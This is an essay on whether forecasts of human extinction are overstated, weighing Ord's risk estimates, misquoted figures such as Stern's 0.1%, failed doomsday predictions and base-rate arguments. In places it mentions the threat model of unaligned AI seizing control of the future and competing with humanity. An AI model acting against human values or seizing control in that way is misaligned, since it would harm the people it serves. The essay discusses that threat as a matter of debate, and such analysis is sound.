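# Are forecasts of human extinction exaggerated? The critics' evidence and the replies

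## The forecasts in dispute and three objections to them

Few people deny that human extinction, the death of every human being, could happen. Critics argue that the philosophers, scientists and forecasters who estimate its probability over the next hundred years or so have put it too high, and often call the estimates alarmism. The estimates mostly concern climate change, nuclear war, pandemics (above all those that start from an engineered germ) and artificial intelligence.

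Part of the trouble is that three different outcomes have similar names. Extinction is the death of every human, for example in an asteroid strike. An existential catastrophe is either extinction or a permanent loss of most of humanity's future prospects. *The Precipice* (Ord, 2020), the book whose estimates critics most often attack, also counts an unrecoverable collapse of civilisation and an inescapable dystopia as existential catastrophes. It excludes even a new dark age if people could eventually recover from it. Ord's example of the dystopia, in *Fireside Chat with Toby Ord* (2018), is a Nazi Reich that lasted a million years, with plenty of people still alive. A global catastrophe kills a large share of humanity, often set at 10%, and people may recover from it completely. The Black Death is the usual example. The risk-communication consultant Peter Sandman, in *Car Crashes and Mass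 Extinction Events* (2016), counts only two events in history that reached 10%, both pandemics.

Human extinction would be both an existential catastrophe and a global one, so it can't be more probable than either. Existential and global catastrophes can also occur separately. A plague that killed a tenth of humanity and then ended would be only a global catastrophe, while a permanent tyranny would be an existential catastrophe but could in principle take hold without mass death.

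People often confuse extinction with existential catastrophe, usually without noticing. A data scientist writing for The Conversation correctly reported Ord's total as a chance of "existential catastrophe", but under the headline *Is there really a 1 in 6 chance of human extinction this century?* A machine-written abstract of Wiblin, Koehler and Harris's interview with Ord (2020), *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures*, makes the same mistake. Both the headline and the abstract attribute to Ord a higher chance of extinction than he gave. Critics can make the opposite mistake. Showing that a few million people would survive a nuclear war answers a claim about extinction, but it doesn't refute an estimate that includes collapse without recovery. Similarly, humanity's long survival is a reason to think natural extinction unlikely, but it applies less neatly to collapse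 or dystopia, as MichaelA reports from Ord's own discussion in the forum post *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates*.

### Ord's estimates

The figures below are Ord's personal estimates of the chance that each cause brings about an existential catastrophe within a hundred years.

| Cause | Chance in 100 years | Per cent |
|---|---|---|
| Unaligned AI (AI whose aims conflict with human values) | 1 in 10 | 10 |
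| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 | 3.3 |
| Unforeseen human-made risks | 1 in 30 | 3.3 |
| Other human-made risks | 1 in 50 | 2 |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 | 0.1 |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 | 0.1 |
| Other environmental damage | 1 in 1,000 | 0.1 |
| Natural pandemics | 1 in 10,000 | 0.01 |
| Supervolcanic eruption | 1 in 10,000 | 0.01 |
| Asteroid impact | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.0001 |
| All causes | 1 in 6 | 17 |

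If the rows are treated as independent, they combine to about 18%, close to his rounded total. Nearly all of that comes from the four largest risks. Climate change, nuclear war and other environmental damage together add about a quarter of a percentage point, so refuting the climate estimate would leave the rounded total at 1 in 6. Without the AI row, the total drops to about 9%. "Unforeseen" and "other" risks together account for about five points. The "other" group includes dystopias, nanotechnology, microbes brought back from other planets, aliens and radical scientific experiments. The "unforeseen" estimate is, by definition, a guess about risks nobody has identified, so it's hard to see what evidence could settle it.

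Ord warned readers not to take the numbers "to be completely objective". He meant them to show the right order of magnitude (the nearest factor of ten), and he allowed that each could easily be three times higher or lower, which for AI means anything from about 3% to 30%. A commenter on MichaelA's post pointed out that these two caveats amount to the same thing. A factor of √10, or about 3.2, is half an order of magnitude, so a number that is off by more than that belongs to a different power of ten.

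MichaelA found a factor of three surprisingly precise for such a topic, and thought that a researcher could spend a decade on an estimate and still be unsure of its order of magnitude. MichaelA also raises a problem with the AI row. Ord concentrates on a system that seizes control of the future, but he also mentions deliberate misuse and a slow handover of power to machines. People who quote his 1 in 10 rarely ask whether it covers only the seizure of control. If it does, his figure for AI as a whole should be higher.

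A data scientist writing in The Conversation compares Ord's 1 in 6 estimate with a weather forecast. A forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on one in six of the days given a 1 in 6 chance of rain. Checking Ord's estimate this way would require outcomes from many centuries, so the data scientist treats his table as closer to a ranking, with AI well above climate change and climate change well above asteroids.

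Asteroids are the case where past frequencies do help. Jean-Marc Salotti used the record of impacts on the Moon to estimate the chance of an extinction-level strike in the next century at around 1 in 300 million. Ord's estimate is 300 times as high. Differing definitions may again explain some of the gap, since Salotti considered only extinction and Ord included any permanent ruin.

Ord revisited his estimates in a February 2024 talk, *The Precipice Revisited*, and said that "none of them have moved that far". He said climate risk had fallen because the worst emission paths and the most extreme warming both looked less likely. Nuclear risk had risen after the invasion of Ukraine, with the last arms-control treaty between the United States and Russia running out, and the largest private funder of work on nuclear peace had left the field. He added that he knew of no scientific pathway from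 an all-out war with the arsenals of the time to extinction, which was one reason his original nuclear estimate was low.

He called the picture on pandemics mixed because several Covid-19 vaccines arrived within a year, when experts had expected to wait at least two years, but governments then spent disappointingly little on preparing for the next outbreak. He also called the picture on AI mixed, because governance had improved but very large companies were racing each other. In the November 2025 interview *Will AI Destroy Humanity?*, he called the case for AI risk "certainly less speculative now" than when he wrote the book, but granted that bright people in the field still thought it overblown.

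The book's *Errata* correct the text, which had overstated the frequency of Toba-sized supervolcanic eruptions by a factor of ten. The table didn't change, because Ord had calculated its supervolcano entry from the correct figure.

### Annual risk, century risk and the Stern figure

Some forecasters give a risk per year and others a risk per century. If the yearly chance of extinction is p, constant and independent from year to year, the chance of surviving n years is (1 − p)^n, and the chance of extinction within n years is 1 − (1 − p)^n. With p at 0.1% and n at 100, that is 1 − 0.999^100, or 9.5%. This is slightly less than the 10% obtained by multiplying 0.1% by 100, because extinction can only happen once.

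The formula can also convert risk per century into risk per year. Ord's 1 in 6 per century becomes about 0.18% a year, and his 1 in 1,000 for climate change becomes roughly 1 in 100,000 a year. A reader who doesn't check whether "1 in 1,000" is per century or per year can be wrong by a factor of a hundred.

The assumption that p never changes is strong. If the risk stays at 0.1% a year, humanity's chance of surviving another 10,000 years is about 1 in 22,000. Someone who expects a few dangerous centuries followed by a safer age can't use the formula over those 10,000 years.

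The 9.5% figure became famous in 2016 through the report *Global Catastrophic Risks 2016*. Symons explains in *Existential risk #1* that the Global Challenges Foundation, the Global Priorities Project and Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute produced the report together. The 9.5% is based on a 0.1% figure from the Stern Review, the British government's 2006 study of the economics of climate change.

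Stern needed a discount rate, the rate at which an economist shrinks future benefits to compare them with present costs. He saw no moral reason to care less about people because they will live later, but he allowed for the possibility that there will be no people later. So he discounted by a 0.1% chance of extinction each year, a figure he assumed for his model and had not measured. At that rate, a benefit a hundred years away keeps 0.999^100 of its weight, or about 90.5%. The remaining 9.5% is the figure that appeared in the news ten years later.

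In the body of the 2016 report, the Global Priorities Project wrote that the Stern Review had "suggested" a 0.1% yearly chance of extinction, which Sandman calls technically accurate but misleading. He also points out that, in a full-page pull-quote, the report called the figure an "estimate" and concluded that a typical person was over five times likelier to die in an extinction event than in a car crash.

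The Atlantic published a story based on that comparison on 29 April. A few days later Geier (2016) repeated it in Fortune's *Don’t Worry About Car Crashes, You’re Just Going to Die in an Extinction Event*, which gave an American's odds of dying in a crash as 1 in 9,395 a year, or 1 in 120 over a lifetime. Slashdot's summary, *Global Catastrophe, Even Human Extinction, Isn't All That Unlikely*, attributed to the Global Challenges Foundation an estimate of 0.1% a year, or 9.5% a century, for climate change and accidental nuclear war in particular. Stern's assumption had been about extinction from any cause. The 9.5% figure is nearly fifty times the combined 0.2% a century that Ord gave for climate change and nuclear war four years later, and Ord's figures cover a broader class of outcomes.

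A critic on Tumblr caught the error. The Global Priorities Project then posted an erratum that conceded the 0.1% was a modelling assumption and linked to the critique. It also got The Atlantic to amend its article, although the magazine's correction note gave the assumption as ".01", which is ten times too high. The report had also defined its catastrophes as events that kill at least 10% of humanity, but used a number for events that kill everyone. Sandman observes that this second error understated the risk, since the lesser disaster must be more likely.

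He also thinks the report's main point survives. People wear seat belts even though they don't expect to crash, and they might reasonably prepare for a catastrophe in the same way. That's fair, but how much preparation is justified depends on the size of the risk, and the erratum had just removed the figure that seemed to show it.

People who worry about extinction were not the only ones to make this mistake. Sandman recalls that in 2004 a health economist at the US Centers for Disease Control ran a set of assumptions about a flu pandemic through a program, and the press reported the result, 2 to 7.4 million deaths, as the agency's prediction.

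### Three objections

The Stern episode was a blunder, and those responsible admitted it. Critics of extinction forecasts also have broader objections, which would apply even if every number were quoted correctly.

One objection is that people have predicted the end many times and it hasn't come. On this view, a new prediction should start from a low base rate, meaning the share of earlier predictions that came true. The economist Julian Simon spent much of his career disputing forecasts of famine and exhausted resources, and the psychologist Steven Pinker has extended the argument to more recent fears of technological ruin. Ord replies that surviving old hazards is weak evidence about hazards that people have only just created. Scott Alexander, the psychiatrist who reviewed *The Precipice* on his blog Slate Star Codex, doubts that failed predictions about one subject are much evidence about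 another.

The objection from inflated tails is about method. A tail is the extreme, improbable end of a range of outcomes, where there are few data or none. The philosopher David Thorstad and the pseudonymous blogger titotal argue that the usual ways of estimating risks in the tail inflate the estimate, whether the forecaster extends a curve fitted to small disasters, multiplies a string of guesses or picks the most frightening item from a list of uncertain ones. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor doubt that anyone has a sound basis for putting a probability on extinction by AI.

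Other methods give very low estimates. The forum post *Can a conflict cause human extinction?* describes how its author fitted 111 types of statistical distribution to past deaths from war and terrorism and got "astronomically low" yearly odds of extinction. Ord responds to such results by arguing that a tiny calculated risk is no more trustworthy than the calculation behind it.

Critics also object that forecasters neglect adaptation. They say forecasters work out what a hazard would do to people who carry on as before, when people actually move, change crops, invent vaccines and pass laws. Simon regarded human ingenuity as the resource that makes up for shortages of the others. Narayanan and Kapoor make a related argument about AI, which they expect to spread through the economy slowly enough for institutions to build defences as it does. Luke Kemp, who studies how societies collapse, has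 been the main opponent of this view on climate. He argues that researchers have barely looked at the worst outcomes, and that a warming climate can make other disasters worse while people are trying to cope with them.

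## Doomsday forecasts whose dates have passed

David Rode and Paul Fischbeck of Carnegie Mellon University looked for forecasts of climate-caused apocalypse made by public figures since the first Earth Day in 1970, and found 79. They posted the collection as *List of Climate-Related Apocalyptic Predictions* (2019) and analysed it in *Apocalypse now?* (2021). By the end of 2020, the dates of 48 forecasts (61%) had passed. All 48 were wrong, according to the university's summary, *The risks of communicating extreme climate forecasts* (2021).

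Over half a century, the average distance to the predicted catastrophe barely changed, from 22 years in the 11 forecasts made before 2000 to 21 years in the 68 made later. About 43% of the 79 forecasts gave no hint that the date might be uncertain. Scientists mentioned uncertainty in 81% of their forecasts, while non-scientists did so in fewer than half. Rode and Fischbeck counted search results and found that forecasts without any hedging were more visible online, so they suspect that the media's bias may be "anti-uncertainty" rather than "anti-science". Fame might also explain some of the pattern, since famous people get more coverage whether or not they hedge.

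The sampling method limits what the list can show. Rode and Fischbeck worked from websites and internet searches, which favour forecasts that prominent people made and others later repeated, especially spectacular failures. A scientist who correctly warned in 1985 that reefs would bleach probably wouldn't appear, because few people would call bleaching an apocalypse. The small number of forecasts from before 2000 may reflect what is online more than how many people were predicting disaster in the 1970s. The sampling method also complicates the finding about visibility, because a forecast with almost no web presence had little chance of entering the sample.

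The expired forecasts are also biased towards short deadlines. Since only 11 forecasts predate 2000, at least 37 of the 48 expired ones were made in 2000 or later, with deadlines at most about two decades away. A forecast for 2100 can't have failed yet. The 48 misses are a useful record of what well-known people got wrong, but they don't give a failure rate for climate warnings in general, because nobody counted all the warnings.

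Some of the misses are also hard to score because they were deadlines for action. Rode singles out Prince Charles, who warned of "irretrievable ecosystem collapse" if people didn't act, and who set a new date when the old one passed. The campaign group Net Zero Watch lists several of his deadlines in *A Short History Of Climate Alarm*. In July 2009 he gave the world 96 months, in July 2015 he gave it 35 years, and in July 2019 he said the next 18 months would be decisive. The world hadn't ended when the 96 months ran out in 2017, but Charles had only claimed that by then it would be too late to save it, and the world's survival doesn't show whether he was right. He can still be criticized for replacing 96 months with 35 years, since he had either changed his mind or been careless with the numbers.

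"Apocalypse" is also a loose word that can include ecosystem collapse, which isn't human extinction. The philosopher Neil Levy observes that predictions of extinction are less common for climate change than for AI. Rode and Fischbeck don't conclude that climate science is wrong. They think forecasters err when they move from a physical event, such as a rise in sea level, to its consequences for people, who may build defences or cut emissions in the meantime. They advise scientists to "think small" and make frequent short-range forecasts with honestly stated error bars, so that the public can check the results before being asked to believe a bigger forecast.

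### Ehrlich's famines

Paul Ehrlich, the Stanford biologist who died in March 2026, is the most famous of the failed forecasters. In *The Population Bomb*, Ehrlich (1968) declared that the battle to feed humanity was over. The original edition predicted that famines would come in the 1970s and that hundreds of millions of people would starve "in spite of any crash programs", as quoted in a review, Fifth Estate's *Earth Read-Out* (1969). In the 1971 revision, Ehrlich changed the date to "the 1970s and 1980s" and allowed that such programs could save many lives.

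Ehrlich hedged more in the body of the book than in its opening lines. In a passage from an early edition, quoted by the advocacy group American Vision, he wrote that optimists expected the existing misery to last perhaps another two decades, while pessimists expected massive famines, possibly in the early 1970s and "certainly by the early 1980's". He thought most of the evidence favoured the pessimists. People remember the opening lines, which fits Rode and Fischbeck's finding on hedging and visibility.

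Ehrlich had evidence for his forecast. Food production in poor countries had kept up with population for about a decade after the Second World War, then began to fall behind around 1958. Harvests were bad in 1965 and 1966, and by his account food per person worldwide fell 2% in 1966. The United States shipped a quarter of its wheat crop to India that year. Ehrlich knew about the new high-yield wheat and rice of the Green Revolution, but thought they could delay famine by "only a decade or two".

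The outcome was close to the opposite of what Ehrlich expected. Reason's *Population Doomster and False Prophet of Ecological Apocalypse Paul Ehrlich Has Died* (2026) reports that world population grew from 3.5 billion in 1968 to 8.3 billion. The death rate, which Ehrlich had said nothing could stop from rising substantially, fell from 12 per 1,000 people to 8 in 2023. It also reports that life expectancy rose from 57 to 73, and that the undernourished share of people in developing countries fell from 37% around 1970 to 8.2% in 2024. Famines did kill millions of people after 1968. The free-market Competitive Enterprise Institute acknowledges this in *The Real Population Bomb*, but argues that none of them was caused by world food production falling behind population.

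Ehrlich's forecast that at least ten million people, mostly children, would starve in each year of the 1970s is harder to refute than his forecast of a rising death rate. He also cited an estimate that 10 to 20 million were already starving each year, so his minimum implied no increase. He admitted that such totals were open to dispute, because hungry people usually die of some disease before they die of hunger.

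Two second-hand accounts by Paul Ehrlich's critics attribute worse predictions to him. According to *Paul Ehrlich Was Wrong—but He Still Changed the World*, in The Free Press, he predicted 100 to 200 million starvation deaths a year and a world population of perhaps 1.5 billion by 1985. An article from the Hoover Institution reports that *The End of Affluence*, which he wrote with his wife Anne six years after *The Population Bomb*, raised the predicted toll to a billion deaths by the mid-1980s.

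None of this was a forecast of extinction. The usual threshold for a global catastrophe is the death of a tenth of humanity, which in 1968 was about 350 million people, so "hundreds of millions" of deaths would have come near that threshold or passed it. The drop to 1.5 billion would have passed it easily and still left more people alive than in 1850. The closest Ehrlich came to forecasting extinction in the book's prologue was a remark that mankind would "breed itself into oblivion" unless births and deaths came into balance, and he gave no date for this.

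Forty years later Ehrlich told Publishers Weekly that the Green Revolution had done better than he and his wife expected. In *The Population Bomb Revisited* (2009), the Ehrlichs conceded that their scenarios were "way off, especially in their timing", and said they had underestimated the resilience of the world system. They still thought the book had raised problems that people should have been considering in 1968. Down To Earth's sympathetic obituary, *Paul Ehrlich, often called alarmist for dire warnings about human harms* (2026), calls the warnings overstated but plausible at the time.

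Calling the famine forecast plausible seems fair, given the poor harvests of 1965 and 1966. The defence that the famine is merely late is much weaker, because defenders could say so no matter how much time passed without one. They also can't easily say that the world escaped by heeding the warning, since Ehrlich wrote in 1968 that crash programs wouldn't prevent the deaths.

A false alarm can also do a great deal of damage if governments believe it. Ehrlich used his forecast to argue for compulsory population control if voluntary methods failed. After a scientific journal published a tribute calling him a visionary, the journalist Jerusalem Demsas recalled in *Paul Ehrlich was wrong about everything* (2026) that he had favoured pressing India to sterilise men who already had several children, with American helicopters to help.

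### The bet on five metals

In 1980 Ehrlich and Julian Simon bet on whether raw materials would become scarcer. With help from John Harte and John Holdren, Ehrlich chose a $1,000 basket of five metals, made up of chromium, copper, nickel, tin and tungsten. If the basket cost more in 1990, after inflation, Simon would pay the difference, and if it cost less, Ehrlich would. In October 1990 Ehrlich posted Simon a cheque for $576.07, because the basket's real price had fallen by almost 58%. They never agreed on terms for a rematch.

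Economics textbooks retell the story, and some commentators take it as proof that resources aren't running out. Kiel, Matheson and Golembiewski (2010), in *Luck or skill?*, asked how the same bet would have gone in other years. They took US Geological Survey prices from 1900 to 2008, adjusted them for inflation, and imagined spending an equal sum on each of the five metals at the start of each of the 99 possible ten-year periods. Ehrlich would have won 61 of them (61.6%), with an average gain of 12.8%. Over 25-year periods he would have won 50 of 84. The decade he actually bet on was one of the 15 worst for him.

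Simon was lucky, but the reanalysis doesn't show that Ehrlich was right. The 99 periods overlap heavily (1950–1960 shares nine of its ten years with 1951–1961), and the data contain only about ten separate decades, so winning 61 of these bets is much weaker evidence than winning 61 of 99 independent ones. The end date also matters, because prices had soared since 2000 and the periods ending in 2008 gave Ehrlich his best results. In an earlier count by McClintick and Emmett, which Kiel and colleagues cite, Simon would have won five of the century's ten decades by large margins, and also a single bet over the whole century.

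Metal prices are a poor test of scarcity. A price can rise because a war closes a mine or because speculators expect other people to buy, and it can fall in a recession while the ore in the ground keeps shrinking. Cartels also distort prices. The price of tin, one of the five metals Ehrlich chose, collapsed in 1985 when the international body that had been propping it up ran out of money. Even a perfect measure of metal scarcity would be weak evidence about famine, let alone extinction, because Simon could have lost the bet in a decade when everybody ate better.

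### Predictions and conditional projections

A conditional projection is a claim that an event would happen if a trend continued or nobody responded. Readers often overlook the condition and take the projection as a prediction that the event will happen. The best example is a projection whose date arrived on Friday 13 November 2026.

Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960), in *Doomsday*, published in the journal Science, fitted a curve to 24 estimates of world population over two thousand years. In ordinary exponential growth a population grows by the same percentage every year and never becomes infinite. The three researchers supposed that humans are different because they communicate and cooperate, so that a larger population overcomes its environment more easily and grows at a faster percentage rate. This assumption leads to the formula

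N = K / (t₀ − t)^k

where N is the population in year t, and t₀ is the year in which the bottom of the fraction reaches zero and N becomes infinite. Their best fit put k at 0.99, K at 179 billion and t₀ at 2026.87. Because k is almost 1, the population is roughly 179 billion divided by the number of years left. Each time the remaining years halve, the population about doubles.

Von Foerster and colleagues' date came from the figure 2026.87, because .87 of a year falls on 13 November. The margin of error was 5.5 years either way, so the exact day was a joke. According to the paper's subtitle, population would approach infinity if it grew as it had for two millennia. Von Foerster and colleagues proposed avoiding this by cutting the birth rate by about half. Within weeks, Science News left the condition out of its headline, *Humanity to Annihilate Itself on Nov. 13, 2026* (1960). Without the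 condition, the paper's claim read as a dated forecast of human extinction, which is rare.

IBTimes UK's *'Another Doomsday?'* (2026) reports that the curve came closer than many professional projections in the 1970s and 1980s, but that the real population fell behind it from about 1993. For the middle of 2024 the formula gives about 76 billion people, while the United Nations figure, cited in Südostschweiz's *Weltuntergang am 13. November 2026?* (2026), is 8.2 billion. Pushing doomsday back by the full 5.5 years still gives about 23 billion. The extrapolation failed because its condition did not hold. The birth rate is now slightly under half its 1960 level, which is almost exactly the remedy the paper proposed.

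Birth rates fell, but it doesn't follow that they fell because of the forecast in Science. Even Ehrlich described how parents in industrial countries had come to want fewer children once children cost more than they earned. A social-media post that Ta Nea reproduced on the forecast date in *«Ημέρα της Κρίσεως» η 13η Νοεμβρίου 2026* (2026) therefore goes too far in claiming that the forecast helped to prove itself wrong.

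### Nuclear war and epidemics

The novelist and physicist C. P. Snow made the classic dated forecast of nuclear disaster in *The Moral Un-Neutrality of Science*, a speech to American scientists in December 1960. He said that if the arms race went on, China and several other states would have nuclear weapons within six years, and some of the bombs would go off within ten. He called this a certainty and a disarmament agreement only a risk. China tested a bomb in 1964, and the superpowers' arsenals kept growing. But fewer countries joined the race than Snow expected, the main nuclear powers agreed to a partial test ban in 1963, and by 1970 nobody had set off a nuclear weapon except in tests. His condition was only partly met, so the forecast didn't clearly fail, but his certainty was unjustified.

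President Kennedy also made a conditional forecast in March 1963, when he told reporters he feared there might be ten nuclear powers by 1970 and 15 or 20 by 1975 unless efforts to stop the spread succeeded. By 1975 there were six or seven, depending on whether one counts Israel's undeclared arsenal. The Non-Proliferation Treaty had come into force in 1970, so governments may have heeded his warning.

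The political scientist Graham Allison wrote in *Nuclear Terrorism* (2004) that, if the world stayed on its existing course, a nuclear terrorist attack on America within a decade was more likely than not. No such attack happened. That counts only moderately against him, because a forecaster who gives events a 55% chance should expect nearly half of them not to happen.

Snow, Kennedy and Allison weren't forecasting extinction. The 1955 Russell-Einstein Manifesto did warn that a war with hydrogen bombs might end the human race, but it gave no date and didn't claim that such a war would happen.

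Forecasts of epidemic deaths can give enormous numbers that depend on a condition readers easily miss. In September 2005 David Nabarro, who had just taken charge of the United Nations' response to avian flu, said that a pandemic could kill between 5 million and 150 million people. The World Health Organization quickly directed reporters back to 2 to 7.4 million, a range the press had misreported as a prediction the year before. Nabarro's figure depended on the virus learning to spread easily between people, which it didn't do. The virus killed several hundred people over the next two decades. A different virus caused a flu pandemic in 2009, but it was so much milder than he had feared that the death toll fell below even his very wide range.

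In 2014, during the West African Ebola epidemic, Meltzer and colleagues at the American Centers for Disease Control and Prevention published *Estimating the Future Number of Cases in the Ebola Epidemic*. It projected 550,000 cases in Liberia and Sierra Leone by 20 January 2015, or 1.4 million after a correction for unreported cases. The researchers stated that both figures assumed no further intervention and no change in people's behaviour. They also calculated that the epidemic would almost end if about 70% of patients were in treatment units or other places where they were unlikely to spread the disease. The whole epidemic, including Guinea, produced about 28,600 reported cases.

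The figure of 1.4 million should not be counted as a failed prediction, though it would be generous to credit the foreign response with the whole difference between that figure and the actual number of cases. New cases in Liberia were already falling before most of the treatment units built by the United States had opened, probably because Liberians had changed how they cared for the sick and buried the dead. A model that assumes behaviour stays the same will overestimate cases whenever frightened people become more careful.

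### Warnings that were right or too mild

A hand-picked list of successful forecasts is no more representative than one of failures, and after an event it's easy to find someone who predicted it. Still, some warnings were specific enough to count as successes.

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that the gases in spray cans and refrigerators would destroy ozone high in the atmosphere. Eleven years later British scientists reported that ozone over their Antarctic station had fallen by about a third each spring, a larger loss than any model had predicted. The warning was right, and governments agreed in 1987 to restrict the gases, before the worst could happen.

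Official forecasts of AIDS were also too low. At the end of 2000, the United Nations AIDS programme and the World Health Organization estimated that 36.1 million people were living with HIV, over 50% more than the WHO had projected in 1991. A search for failed doomsday forecasts would probably miss both the ozone warning and the AIDS projection.

Several people gave warnings before COVID-19, some more precise than others. In 2007 Cheng and colleagues, microbiologists in Hong Kong, described the SARS-like coronaviruses in horseshoe bats, together with the eating of exotic mammals in southern China, as a "time bomb". They were right about the family of viruses, but scientists still dispute whether the virus reached people by the route they described. Bill Gates said in a 2015 talk that if anything killed over ten million people in the next few decades, it would most likely be a highly infectious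 virus rather than a war.

In September 2019, a few months before the COVID-19 outbreak, *A World at Risk* warned that a fast-moving respiratory disease could kill 50 to 80 million people. The report came from the Global Preparedness Monitoring Board, an independent panel convened by the WHO and the World Bank. The WHO later estimated that the pandemic caused about 14.9 million deaths in 2020 and 2021, including people who died because hospitals were overwhelmed. The board was right about the kind of disease, but the death toll it described was three to five times higher than the WHO's estimate.

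## What failed forecasts and past survival can prove

People have predicted the end of industrial civilisation throughout living memory, but it has survived. Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (2026) lists nuclear war, pollution, exhausted resources, overpopulation, global warming and now artificial intelligence as the predicted causes.

A list of failed forecasts can't prove that the next one is false. The argument is stronger when it treats the list as evidence about how people come to believe in doom. Some of the earlier forecasters were eminent scientists with real data and reasons to think their own case was different. If clever people repeatedly reason their way to forecasts of catastrophe that turn out wrong, similar reasoning deserves little trust, even from a reader who can't find the mistake in it. A new forecaster should start from a low base rate and explain why this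 case is the exception.

### What 48 misses rule out

The 48 expired climate forecasts can help estimate how low the base rate should be. If they were independent, like separate coin tosses, and each had a probability p of coming true, the chance that all of them would fail would be (1 − p)^48.

| Chance each forecast deserved | Chance that all 48 fail |
|---|---|
| 50% | 1 in 280 trillion |
| 10% | 0.6% |
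| 5% | 8.5% |
| 1% | 62% |
| 0.1% | 95% |
| 0 | 100% |

If each forecast had a 10% chance of coming true, it would be very unlikely for all of them to fail. If each had a 1% chance, their all failing would be the most likely result. Total failure is about 97 times as probable at 1% as at 10%, so someone who began evenly split between those two values should end up about 99% sure of the lower one. The same record is weak evidence for zero over 1%, because it is only 1.6 times as probable at zero. Someone evenly split between 1% and zero should move to about 62% for zero.

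The record of failed forecasts counts against forecasters who sounded sure of themselves. If a forecaster gives each of two independent disasters a 90% chance and neither happens, that result had only a 1-in-100 chance if the forecasts were right. The record does not undermine Ord's estimate of 0.1% over a century for climate change, because 48 forecasts that each deserved 0.1% would nearly always all fail.

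The record of failed forecasts can't supply a base rate by itself, though critics sometimes want it to. Laplace's rule of succession, a standard way to estimate a chance from a run of failures, starts by treating every value from 0 to 100% as equally plausible. After 48 failures and no successes, it gives 1/50, or 2%. A critic who starts out believing that apocalypses are very rare will get a much smaller number, but mostly because of that starting belief.

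The forecasts, such as Prince Charles's successive deadlines, also weren't independent tests. *futurist predictions*, an essay on the records of people who predict technology for a living, describes poor forecasters who apply one big idea to every subject, such as the idea that environmental doomsday is coming. If the idea is wrong, their forecasts fail together.

Suppose the 48 forecasts form 12 groups of four, and the forecasts in each group are either all right or all wrong. If each group had a 10% chance of being right, the chance that all 48 forecasts fail is 28%, compared with 0.6% if the forecasts were independent. If all 48 depend on a single idea, the chance rises to 90%. The failures are then very weak evidence that 10% was too high.

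Dependence among the failures can help critics as well as forecasters. If the failures came from a shared habit of mind, critics can look for that habit in current forecasters. *futurist predictions* also describes poor forecasters as people who rarely examine their past errors and who advertise the few guesses that came out roughly right. A reader can check for those faults without knowing whether AI is dangerous.

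### Alexander's reply

Scott Alexander answered the argument from failed forecasts in 2024, after seeing people dismiss fears about AI by pointing out that people had once been afraid of coffee. He thinks the inference is so bad that he has trouble understanding why anyone makes it. He accepts that some fears came to nothing, but notes that people worried too little about tobacco, leaded petrol and the tensions in Europe before the First World War. He also doubts that the fear of coffee was baseless, because kings feared that coffee houses would breed revolution, and coffee houses did help revolutionaries to organise.

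Alexander argues that a false alarm is almost no evidence if someone went looking for it, because everybody already knew there was at least one. A false alarm drawn at random from all the alarms in history would be slightly informative. To use the past as a guide, a critic would have to show that false alarms outnumber true alarms that people ignored. Alexander suspects that nobody has done this and that it may be impossible.

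Alexander applies the same standard to a story that supports his own side. The computer scientist Stuart Russell likes to recall that Ernest Rutherford dismissed the idea of getting energy from atoms less than a day before Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. Alexander concedes that one expert's wrong dismissal of atomic energy can't show that superintelligent AI is possible.

There doesn't seem to be a fair count of past predictions of doom from new technology. In *marcel2's quick takes*, the forum user marcel2 reports asking several people in AI safety whether anyone had a dataset of such predictions, and not finding one. marcel2 wanted it to record, among other things, whether several of the people working on each technology had thought it could be very bad for society. That's a sensible variable, because a warning from people who work on a technology is a different kind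 of evidence from a warning by outsiders.

The best answer to Alexander is to consider only forecasts that civilisation would end worldwide by a certain date, because the missing count then matters less. Tobacco and leaded petrol did enormous harm, but neither came close to ending civilisation. No forecast in the narrower class has come true, so a biased search can only have missed failures, and adding those would lower the estimate. A sceptic about extinction can accept all of Alexander's examples, which show that people should take warnings of serious harm seriously.

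I think of this as where the critics' argument stops being silly, but it still gives them less than they want.

 

As the table shows, each forecast could have had a 1% chance of coming true even though none did. Narrowing the set of forecasts also leaves very few cases in which people working on a new technology warned that it could kill everyone and gave a detailed account of the danger.

### Which past cases resemble AI

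Both sides can pick a reference class that suits them, and that choice often determines the result before anyone examines AI itself. No prophecy of the end of the world has come true, for example, while a modest share of the inventions that frightened people did cause serious harm. Some sceptics instead compare AI to announced breakthroughs that other laboratories couldn't reproduce, such as the supposed room-temperature superconductor LK-99. That comparison has become weaker, because millions of people use AI systems every day and the argument is now about what later systems will do.

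Defenders count different forecasts. In *Memetic Judo #1*, a forum post about the argument from failed prophets, Will Petillo points out that most doomsday claims have been religious. He would count only those that a large share of the relevant experts supported. Of the four he names, he judges the Malthusian food crisis false, ozone loss and nuclear war true but averted, and climate change probably true if nobody had acted. He concludes from these that expert-backed doomsday scenarios usually describe real threats to human existence.

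Petillo admits that he made the list from memory and that the scoring is subjective. A bigger problem is that a threat can be real without threatening human existence. Ozone loss was real, but it doesn't follow that it would have killed everyone. Three of his four cases also count as successes only if something that didn't happen would otherwise have happened.

*Memetic Judo #1* includes another inductive argument, which it credits to the AI safety campaigner Connor Leahy. An explosion in a TNT factory can destroy a city block, and a nuclear arsenal can destroy many cities. If the "blast radius" of the most powerful technology keeps growing, it will eventually cover the Earth. Like the critics, this argument extrapolates from history, but it uses a different trend. It is a reasonable case that some technology could one day kill everyone, but it gives no date and no reason to think the technology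 will be AI.

Other defenders compare AI to cases where a more intelligent species met a less intelligent one. Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019) mention in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* that modern humans probably drove some other human species to extinction. But those species were competing animals that nobody had designed, and the dispute is about whether an AI system would compete with people in that way.

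A low base rate doesn't remove the need to examine the particular case. *Rock is Strong* retells Alexander's example of a security guard at a pillow shop. The noises he hears keep turning out to be the wind, so he stops checking. If he hears one noise a night and a robber comes every 15 years, his assumption that it's always the wind is right 99.98% of the time, but he is useless as a guard because he misses every robber. The critics can fairly reply that a guard who called the police every night would be useless too.

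### Disasters that people prevented

Some forecasts of disaster fail because people believed them and acted to prevent the disaster. No disaster happens after a false alarm either, so it takes other evidence to tell the two cases apart.

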